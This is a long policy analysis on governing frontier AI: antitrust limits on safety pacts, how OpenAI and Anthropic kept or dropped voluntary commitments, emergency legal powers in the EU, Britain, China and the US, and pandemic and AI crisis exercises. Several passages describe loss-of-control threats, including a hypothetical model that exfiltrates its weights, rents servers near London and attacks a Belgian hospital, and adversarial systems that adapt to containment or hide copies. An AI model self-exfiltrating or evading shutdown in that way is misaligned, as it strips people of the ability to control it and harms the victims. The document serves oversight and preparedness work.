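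On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes Musk's xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

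The subscribers' suit may well fail. They will have to show that the companies had an agreement, and since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, similar behaviour by several companies has not been enough. Executives who publicly favour a slowdown may simply hold the same opinion. The companies also kept releasing models, so it is hard to see what customers lost.

Antitrust concerns can still discourage cooperation because they have a real legal basis. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence of a rule that barred American engineers from competing on price. It held that a profession cannot justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement among AI companies to stop training for six months would rest on a very similar argument. A president's approval would not give the companies immunity, which normally has to come from Congress.

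OpenAI's pauses raised no antitrust problem because the company acted alone. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a compulsory slowdown, since the law protects lobbying. They can probably agree on how to test or monitor a model, if the standard is open and is not used to exclude rivals. The White House accord carries fairly little antitrust risk because it covers controls and audits and does not limit what anyone may build. The risk grows as an agreement moves from how companies check their models to how fast they may develop them.

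Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position is reasonable because an exemption for "safety" could protect an agreement to keep out new competitors. Guidance would give lawyers something to rely on, though it would not stop private customers from suing.

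Antitrust law can also punish companies that agree to be less careful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American car makers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. But AI companies can loosen their rules without an agreement. Under the clauses on rivals' safeguards, each can do so separately and legally after watching the others, while agreeing to hold back together is legally risky.

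This helps explain why companies that have paused now ask for rules. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to prove their safeguards adequate at successive thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, but it did not specify the level of the threshold or the test for passing it. The proposal may be self-interested, as Stigler would expect, because a company already paying for expensive monitoring gains if its rivals have to pay too, but that does not make it a bad proposal.

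### Collapse or tightening?

The table sorts the promises by what has happened to them. The year's first shock was the April 2026 news of Mythos's hacking ability.

| Promise | What happened | Before or after the first shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | They still stand, but frameworks, state laws and a federal testing scheme now settle who tests what | Mostly before | Bypassed |
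| Publishing a framework (Seoul, 2024) | Twelve companies did so | Before | Mostly kept |
| Anthropic's pledge to hold back without safeguards | Anthropic withdrew it | Before | Discarded |
| Anthropic's reporting on risks | Anthropic added regular reports and outside review | Before | Strengthened |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | OpenAI paused some work and set its own standard for the rest | After | Kept, on a narrow reading |
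| OpenAI's monitoring and containment | OpenAI extended both and added a central halt system | After | Strengthened |
| OpenAI's preparedness team | OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether it still exists | After | Function kept, body disputed |
| White House accord of 2026 | The signatories have shown little publicly | After | Too early to classify |

The view that voluntary rules collapse under pressure fits Anthropic's record well but OpenAI's poorly. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise because of competition, without any accident. OpenAI's worst failure led to more monitoring, several pauses and more outside scrutiny, at considerable cost. Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts that companies will keep the wording of their promises but weaken the practice. Anthropic instead changed the wording openly, while OpenAI kept its wording and made its practice stricter.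 However, OpenAI's narrow reading of "halt" is the kind of reinterpretation Mahoney and Thelen describe.

The opposite view, that shocks tighten voluntary rules, rests largely on the case of OpenAI. OpenAI caused the shock and had to reassure regulators, customers and future investors. In the repeated game, the shock raised both the penalty for being careless and the reward for pressing on. Google, Meta and xAI faced much less of that penalty, and no comparable changes are on record for them. Most of the evidence for OpenAI's improvement also comes from OpenAI, which could reverse the changes as easily as it made them.

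The content of a promise is a better predictor of whether it lasts than either view. Promises to watch, test and report became stronger at both companies, while promises to stop became conditional or were interpreted flexibly. This is probably because monitoring takes about a fifth more computing power, while a company that stops can lose its place in the market. Apart from the hold on its largest run, none of OpenAI's announced pauses in training lasted much longer than two weeks. It is still unknown whether any company would stop for six months while a rival released a better model, which is the situation the Seoul companies' strongest promise was written for.

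## What AI laws and proposals provide for an emergency

If a company will not stop a dangerous model, someone else needs the legal power to stop it. Emergency provisions settle in advance who has that power and what evidence they need to use it. The provisions differ mainly on eight points: what triggers the emergency, who declares it, what they may order, against whom, how fast, for how long, who can review the order, and how normal rules return.

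Laws written for AI mostly don't settle what governments can do in an emergency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover safety frameworks and reports, but neither lets an official halt a model. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers. The EU's AI Act does include a power to withdraw a model. Elsewhere, governments would have to fall back on general emergency laws designed for floods, epidemics, strikes and hostile foreign states.

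### Powers already in force

| Question | EU: AI Act (2024) | Britain: Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | China: Emergency Response Law (2007, revised 2024) | United States: National Emergencies Act (1976) and International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security in the UK | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad |
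| Who declares | European Commission | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that is too slow | Local governments, or the State Council for the gravest events | The president |
| Possible orders | Fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could order | Close sites, control equipment, requisition property | Block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest |
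| Against whom | The model's provider | Anyone in the part of the UK concerned | Organisations and people in the affected area | People and firms under American jurisdiction |
| Speed | No deadline; the company normally has ten working days to comment | Same day | Immediate | Same day |
| Duration | No fixed limit | 30 days, or 7 if Parliament does not approve | Until the threat is under control | One year, renewable without limit |
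| Review | EU courts | Parliament and the courts | Higher authorities, and courts that answer to the Communist Party | Courts; Congress can end it by a law, which the president can veto |
| Return to normal | The Commission lifts the measure | The regulations lapse | The government must announce the end and stop its measures | The president ends the emergency or does not renew it |

The AI Act has no state of emergency, and the Commission uses the same power in a crisis as at any other time. The Commission usually gathers information first. A panel of independent scientists can alert its AI Office to a risk, and the Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce it. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw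 or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine gives companies that sell in Europe a strong incentive to comply, but it does not shut down a model. Article 93 does not allow officials to enter a data centre and stop a model. A recall achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the provider no longer controls the copies.

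The only clause of the AI Act that deals explicitly with urgency relaxes the rules. "High-risk" AI systems, such as some that help run power grids or hospitals, will need an assessment before anyone may use them. Article 46 lets national authorities authorise such a system without the assessment, for a limited time, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police or civil protection services may start using the system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The clause is reasonable, since a rescue team should not have to wait months for an assessment. But if an AI model caused an emergency in Europe, the clause could put less carefully checked AI into service while the Commission was still evaluating that model.

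Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has the strictest time limits of the four. Both Houses of Parliament must approve emergency regulations within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make the regulations only if the need is urgent and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. They cannot use them to ban strikes, conscript people or create offences punishable by more than three months in prison. A minister could probably use the Act to order a British data centre to cut its power if a model running there threatened British hospitals.

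No government has used that part of the Act, even in the pandemic. Ministers argued that it was meant for emergencies that arrive without warning. Instead, they imposed England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020 under a 1984 public health law, which let them act before seeking Parliament's approval. The House of Commons did not debate the regulations until 4 May. Ministers can easily bypass a carefully limited emergency clause when a looser law is available for the same purpose. They would probably have similar choices in an AI emergency, since they also have powers over telecoms networks and national security.

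China has done the most to include AI in its official disaster planning. Its national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping called that April for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. In September, a national standards committee published a guide for companies that offer generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

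The guide tells companies how to respond, but the legal power to compel them comes from older laws. The Emergency Response Law gives governments wide authority over people and property, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communication in a particular area. China could therefore act faster than the EU, but it is less certain whether it would act on the right problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes. The guide takes its ten categories, which include illegal online content and cyberattacks, from a general information security standard. An official could therefore follow the guide and still focus on removing online posts during an emergency.

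The American laws are least suited to a domestic AI accident. The president can act within hours, but only against a threat that comes largely from abroad. That would easily cover a Chinese model but probably not one that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco. Congress also exempted "informational materials", which helped two federal judges block President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A company could argue that the exemption covers model weights.

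The US government has nevertheless restricted who may use American models. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited American limits on access to the latest models from Anthropic and then OpenAI as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. OpenAI limited access because the administration asked it to stagger the release. Such informal pressure is quick, but it has no defined trigger, time limit or judicial review.

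### What is not yet law

Nothing in the next table bound anyone at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| California's expert recommendations, 18 November | Advice, which the governor-elect intends to take up with the legislature from January | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency; cap AI's improvement of itself |
| SAFE AI Act, 19 November | An outline by three members of the US House of Representatives | Stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger" |
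| FRONTIER Act, updated in November | A proposal in Congress | Penalise near-misses; give independent verifiers access inside companies |
| Commons committee report, 18 November | Advice to the British government | Restrict or halt the deployment of a model |
| AI clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament in late November | Inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for refusal |

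California's proposal attracted the most attention. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the panel's recommendations as sweeping. They combine the shutdown power with a requirement that companies develop containment procedures and have them verified. Without such procedures, a company may not know how to carry out a shutdown order or what else will stop working when it does.

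The weak point of these emergency powers is the test for using them. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are both matters of judgement, and that summaries of the two proposals do not say what evidence would meet either test. Whoever holds the power would therefore have to decide under pressure whether it had been met. The objection is fair, though any law needs some room for judgement, since nobody can list every way a model might become dangerous.

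The updated FRONTIER Act would widen reporting to cover models that deceive people and incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and would set up an Office of AI Security. These provisions could help more than a shutdown power in an event like the Hugging Face breach, when the main difficulty was that nobody in authority knew what was happening.

In September, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates it. This would quickly become a problem in an emergency, because several regulators would each be responsible for part of the response.

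The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, any legal right of access to models, and any requirement to report incidents. The committee points out that cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A power to halt deployment would settle such a disagreement only if the institute also had access to the model, so the law needs to provide both.

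The committee also acknowledges that British law has limited power over the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban such a company from selling in Britain but could not easily stop it from training a model in Texas. The committee therefore wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to promote a global convention on AI safety.

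The British government has started with the cyber bill, and has gone further than its 12 October announcement suggested. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that a developer anywhere in the world could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, a British energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer and test its products. Smith warns that companies might respond by releasing models later in Britain, or not at all, and cites research finding that, relative to the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

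Smith also complained that the amendment came at the last stage at which Parliament could properly examine it. The Commons looked at it again on 24 November, when it considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). But the complaint has force, because ministers wrote the proposed emergency power within three weeks of the Medicare case becoming public and left much of the detail to regulations.

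On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and intervene". This was one of four principles in the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The principles are meant to start a conversation with other governments, and they do not specify who in Britain would intervene or under what law.

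### Plans for losing control of a model

Researchers have thought more carefully than legislators about what an AI emergency would look like. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and co-authors, examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three events: a model escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. These examples are useful because each needs a different response. The government would have to stop the model in the first case, catch the thief in the second, and in the third persuade a company to withdraw a product that millions of people use lawfully.

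The proposals that followed concentrate on loss of control. A 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. The same year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues. It grades events by severity and duration, from a "deviation" that people can correct to a "strict" loss of control that they cannot. It also recommends limits on where developers use a model, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. Officials can set these limits today without knowing what the model intends.

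*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest account of what to order in an emergency. It covers only events in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it separates accidents from adversarial systems. In an accident, many AI agents might trade or compete for electricity too fast for people to keep up, and breaking the connection between them ends the danger. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so they have to maintain pressure on it and expect it to adapt.

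| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, other AI systems as countermeasures |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and industry, despite catastrophic side effects |

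Gruetzemacher's measures for accidents resemble the circuit breakers on American stock exchanges. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes until the next day. All eight questions have answers in this case. For example, everyone knows the trigger, nobody has to declare an emergency, and trading resumes at a set time. The exchanges used these halts four times in March 2020 with little controversy. AI has no single public, undisputed measure like a share index.

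The response to an adversary needs two steps, containment and then neutralisation. If officials cut off a data centre, find nothing more to do and reconnect it, a copy of the model may still be there. Gruetzemacher therefore wants them to remove the threat before they lift any restriction. But a hidden copy could survive on an ordinary server, and it is hard to prove that none exists, so an emergency law that lasted until the threat was gone might never end.

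Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside but expects the response to work reasonably well even when they work badly. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because the right response depends heavily on how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose an order costs *C* and prevents harm *L* if the alarm is real, which has a probability *p*. The order is worth giving if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

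*p* > *C*/*L*.

If switching off one rented cluster of computers costs $100,000 and could prevent $10 million of damage, officials should do it when there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real. Disconnecting a whole country from the internet for a day might cost $5 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage, so they would need to be more than 25% sure. If the order works only half the time, the thresholds double to 2% and 50%. Officials can therefore tolerate poor detection when an order is small and reversible, but it is dangerous when the order is large. The calculation also supports Gruetzemacher's recommendation to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, because preparation lowers *C*, the cost of the order, and so lets officials act on weaker evidence.

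### Agreements drafted in advance

When an AI model crosses borders, several governments need to respond at once. In September 2024, scientists from China and the West, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Venice and signed a statement on emergency preparedness. They asked states to agree on preparedness measures through an international body of national AI safety authorities. Its members would have to adopt a few basic measures, such as registers of advanced models and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed beforehand. The statement had unusual support from both sides of the main rivalry in AI, but its signatories could not commit their governments.

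Chatham House wants governments to go further and draft the agreements now. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and enforcement methods without time pressure, and leave the most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty states give up, until states are ready to bring the treaty into force. The text should be in separate parts so that governments can use those that fit the crisis. Existing bodies could also write their own procedures without waiting for a treaty.

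Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a family of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioning. The United States had a full draft ready years before other governments supported it. This shows that a draft can be prepared early and used once it has political support, but no sudden disaster produced that support, so the case is weak evidence about crises. The treaties after Chernobyl are better evidence because they followed a disaster, but they required much less of governments than an AI treaty that might make a country switch off its own companies' computers.

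Chatham House recommends that national governments have contingency powers that start automatically when a defined condition is met. Governments could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a company's operations and contact their counterparts abroad, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. AI safety institutes would have a formal role in the response. The proposal covers more of the eight questions than either the California recommendations or the SAFE AI Act outline, but it leaves each government to decide who is in charge.

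Automatic triggers also have drawbacks. A precise trigger, such as a score on a hacking test, goes out of date as models improve, and a company that knows the threshold can try to stay just under it. A vague trigger lets a minister declare an emergency for other reasons. A sensible compromise would let precise triggers start only limited steps, such as notifying the safety institute and giving its staff access to the model, and require a named person to decide on anything as drastic as a shutdown.

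### A stray model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model. The model copies its weights out of the laboratory, and the copy starts running on computers it has rented from a data centre near London. From there it breaks into a Belgian hospital's network.

| | California (developer) | Britain (rented computers) | Belgium (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
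| What people there can see | Missing data or strange logs, if they are looking | A customer who pays the bill and uses a lot of computing power | An intruder with a British address |
| Who must report | The developer, if the event fits SB 53's narrow definition | The rental company, if its own service is disrupted | The hospital, with a first warning within 24 hours under EU cybersecurity law |
| Who can stop the copy | Nobody directly | The rental company, or police with a warrant | Nobody directly |

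The hospital would probably find out first, as Hugging Face did. The Belgian authorities would see an ordinary cyberattack from Britain, possibly with no sign that an AI model was involved. The developer might be no help for weeks, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done in the Medicare case. The rental company has the least reason to look, since it would see nothing wrong.

Once somebody has traced the attack, the fastest remedy is to call the company renting out the servers. Its contract almost certainly lets it suspend a customer who attacks other people's systems, and it could do so in minutes without a legal order. Most cyberattacks from rented servers end with such a suspension. The law becomes important if the company refuses, cannot be reached or has gone bankrupt.

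British police could then ask a magistrate for a warrant to seize the machines. They would have to suspect a crime, but Britain's computer misuse law applies to what "a person" does with criminal intent, and an AI model is not a person. The police might reasonably suspect a human culprit at first. If the developer confirmed that its model had acted alone, the case for the warrant would weaken just when the police most needed it.

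The Civil Contingencies Act would not help much either. It requires a threat of serious damage in the United Kingdom, where the model could be shut off, but the hospital is in Belgium. Ministers would have to argue that the same model also threatened Britain, which might well be true but would take time to show.

The AI Act does not solve Belgium's problem either. Even if its research exemption did not apply, the Commission could at most order a model withdrawn from the European market, and this model was never on that market. Belgium can ask Britain for help under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which all three countries have joined. Its members keep contact points open day and night and can ask each other to preserve data or to search and seize computers. Each member carries out these requests under its own law, so the British magistrate would still have to decide.

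The developer understands the model best but is the least able to stop it. A company's own stop button, such as OpenAI's Control Room, works only on machines that the company controls. If engineers in California broke into the London computers to delete their own model, they would risk committing a crime in both countries. The American government has no clear power to order anything in London, though it could put pressure on the rental company's head office if the company were American.

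Most of the measures now under discussion would change little here. California's shutdown order would go to the developer, which does not control the copy. The Commons committee wants a power to halt deployment, but nobody has deployed this model. The British AI clause covers developers whose models British companies use, but this model is unreleased. The rest of the cyber bill might do more, since it would regulate large data centres, and the government designed it to let ministers direct regulated organisations when national security is at risk. The law still lacks an order that could be given to whoever owns the computers, based on what the software is doing rather than on who is to blame, and available when the victims are abroad.

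Getting the computers switched off would be harder still if they were in China, which has not joined the Budapest Convention. Chinese officials could probably do it within hours, but to ask them, the developer would have to reveal that its model weights, its most valuable secret, were on a server in their country. The American government might well prefer to say nothing. An agreement drafted in advance could help by providing, for instance, that the host country deletes the weights while observers from the other country watch. Neither government has much reason to trust such a promise yet.

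Few countries are ready for an AI emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The gaps were particularly clear in emergency response and in exchanging information across borders. Governments keep some of their plans secret, so actual readiness may be a little better.

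### Abuse, and the alternative of improvising

The main objection to emergency powers is that governments misuse them and do not give them back. The standard example is the US National Emergencies Act, which limits an emergency to one year but lets the president alone extend it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have legally renewed it every year for more than four decades. The president alone could also extend the NSA's secret wiretapping programme.

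A power to stop AI models would also be more tempting to misuse than a power over flood defences. A government could use it to punish a company whose chatbot criticised ministers, to protect a national champion from a foreign rival, or to keep the best models for its own agencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffered more after disasters where emergencies were easier to declare, which is a reason to take the risk of misuse seriously. As more hospitals, banks and newspapers come to depend on AI, an order to switch off a model will also do more harm to innocent people.

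Defenders of such powers reply that a government without them will improvise in a crisis, and that improvised powers have no limits. Chatham House adds that improvising is probably too slow for an AI crisis. Britain had to improvise in 2007, and Parliament took five months to pass a law for taking over Northern Rock. The informal restrictions on American models in 2026 illustrate the lack of limits, because a company has no formal order to appeal when the White House makes a request.

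The reply is good but incomplete, because it assumes that a government with a limited power will use that power instead of improvising. American officials did not do so after 11 September, and British ministers did not in 2020. In both cases the written power was narrower or more awkward to use than officials wanted. A clause with very strict limits may therefore protect people less than a slightly looser one that ministers would use, especially if the law also bars them from using other powers for the same purpose.

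The objection is also stronger for some orders than for others. A mistaken order to suspend one account on one cluster for 72 hours does little damage, and a judge can review it the following week. A power to halt all of a company's training, or to cut a region off the internet, could do enormous damage and be hard to reverse. Legislators could reasonably let an official issue the smaller order alone, but require parliament to vote on the larger one within days and to approve each extension by a larger majority than the last. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule for states of emergency. The National Assembly can approve the first extension by a simple majority, but any later extension needs 60% of the members.

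## Exercises and scenario studies

Governments can test some of their emergency arrangements by rehearsing them. In a tabletop exercise, officials sit in one room, hear how a fictional crisis unfolds and discuss what they would do. In a command post exercise, they work from their usual offices and phone and email each other as they would in a real emergency. There have been few AI emergencies to compare with the rehearsals. Health offers a better comparison because Britain and the United States each rehearsed a pandemic in the few years before COVID-19.

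### Two pandemic rehearsals

More than 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus on 18–20 October 2016, including officials from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local emergency planning groups. The scenario began in week seven of an influenza pandemic that might affect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it.

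Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) calls the command structures a sound basis for a response but finds the country's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It lists 22 lessons. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted social care could cope. The 2011 national flu strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed.

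The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, simulated an outbreak of bird flu on 13–16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was supposed to lead the response, but it had no way to assign tasks to other departments, according to its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). HHS would also need more than $10 billion immediately, and the main federal disaster fund would probably not pay for a pandemic.

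| Weakness found | Fixed before the pandemic? | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: social care could not absorb hospital patients | No | Hospitals in England moved about 25,000 patients into care homes within a month, many without a test |
| Britain: no emergency legislation was ready | Yes, officials drafted a bill | Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March, building on the draft |
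| United States: HHS could not direct other departments | No | In March the White House put FEMA, the disaster agency, in charge of operations |
| United States: no money was ready | No | Congress approved $8.3 billion in March, nine weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak |
| United States: factories could not make enough masks | No | Hospitals ran short, and states bid against each other for supplies |

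Officials knew about these weaknesses and mostly did not fix them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that work on 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons was still incomplete in June 2020. The ministers' committee that ordered the follow-up work in February 2017 never met again. The officials' board overseeing it did not meet for a year from November 2018, while staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without this interruption. Former ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal preparations had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to pandemic work.

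The board's existence may even have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he found it "reassuring" that a structure was in place to deal with the lessons.

American officials had less time to act on Crimson Contagion. The head of preparedness at HHS signed the summary of its findings on 9 December 2019, three weeks before WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. That criticism is a little unfair given the short time, but many of the problems were much older. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 interagency exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019. The agencies did not routinely work together to find out why the same problems kept coming back.

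### How well the rehearsals predicted 2020

Exercises find so many weaknesses that some are bound to turn up later, so the table makes the exercises look like better forecasts than they are. GAO auditors identified more than 500 findings in 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks. A list that long can include most of what eventually goes wrong without showing officials what to fix first.

Both countries also rehearsed mainly for influenza rather than a coronavirus. No British exercise had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and Cygnus started too late in its simulated pandemic for anyone to practise stopping the spread. Exercise Alice, held the same year, simulated a coronavirus outbreak and did raise the question of quarantine. But the government did not share its report with local councils, whose association learned of the exercise only in 2022.

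Some obstacles proved smaller than they had looked in the exercise. In March 2020 President Trump declared an emergency under federal disaster law, which opened the fund that HHS had expected to be unavailable. But no exercise could show how seriously a president would take the threat. The Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that the administration's first actions "did not reflect the severity of the crisis".

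Exercises seem better at revealing missing supplies, money and laws than at predicting what leaders will do. Only the Cygnus findings that led to a finished product, such as the draft bill, were of much use in 2020.

Britain has since changed how it rehearses for pandemics. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outsiders challenging the plans. Exercise Pegasus followed in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and it began with the first outbreak, according to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 flu strategy, about nine years after the Cygnus report suggested a review. The full findings are due this winter.

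### Rehearsing an AI crisis

In June 2024, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the American government's first exercise with industry on an AI incident. The four-hour exercise was held at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts, according to SecurityWeek. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists those three companies among the participants. They simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system and worked out what the government and companies would need to tell each other.

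WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* reported that lessons from this exercise would go into a playbook on how companies and government should cooperate, and CISA published one in January 2025. But the playbook is voluntary. The exercise also dealt mostly with attacks on AI systems, whereas AI models were the attackers in the Hugging Face breach two years later.

In spring 2025 RAND ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, for two hours each, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), hackers of unknown origin took over vehicles, drones and water and power systems, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had spread around the world.

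The players could not agree on a response until they knew who was to blame. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to shut down networks. They found some steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also noticed that the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

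*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. A rival then released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem. The paper reports that the players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had defined one beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

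RAND published those findings on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach, so the summer's incidents were a fair test of them. Australia's response to the Medicare breach supports the findings, because officials were slow to see the breach's wider implications and depended on OpenAI for the facts. But people who had read the reporting laws could have predicted the dependence on developers without running an exercise.

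Other exercises have mainly produced recommendations. The Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start work on the most difficult scenarios immediately. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the American Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an exercise in which players acting as government departments had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on a later RAND exercise about AI and biology to propose better biological surveillance and early warning. There is little public evidence that these exercises have led any government to change a law or procedure.

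### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Each exercise covers one scenario, and the real crisis will probably be a different one. Britain's official risk register put flu at the top from 2008 to 2020, for example, and the country's plans did not fit COVID-19. Capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades, tries to avoid this problem. Planners collect many different scenarios and identify the government abilities that would be useful in most of them, without estimating which scenario is most likely.

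*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that applied capability-based planning to four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no dimensions divide each class into eight kinds of scenario. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether a few actors control the technology or many have it, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

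The method is meant to stop planners from filling the list of scenarios with whatever worries them most. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national planning were about terrorism. Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations were probably empty.

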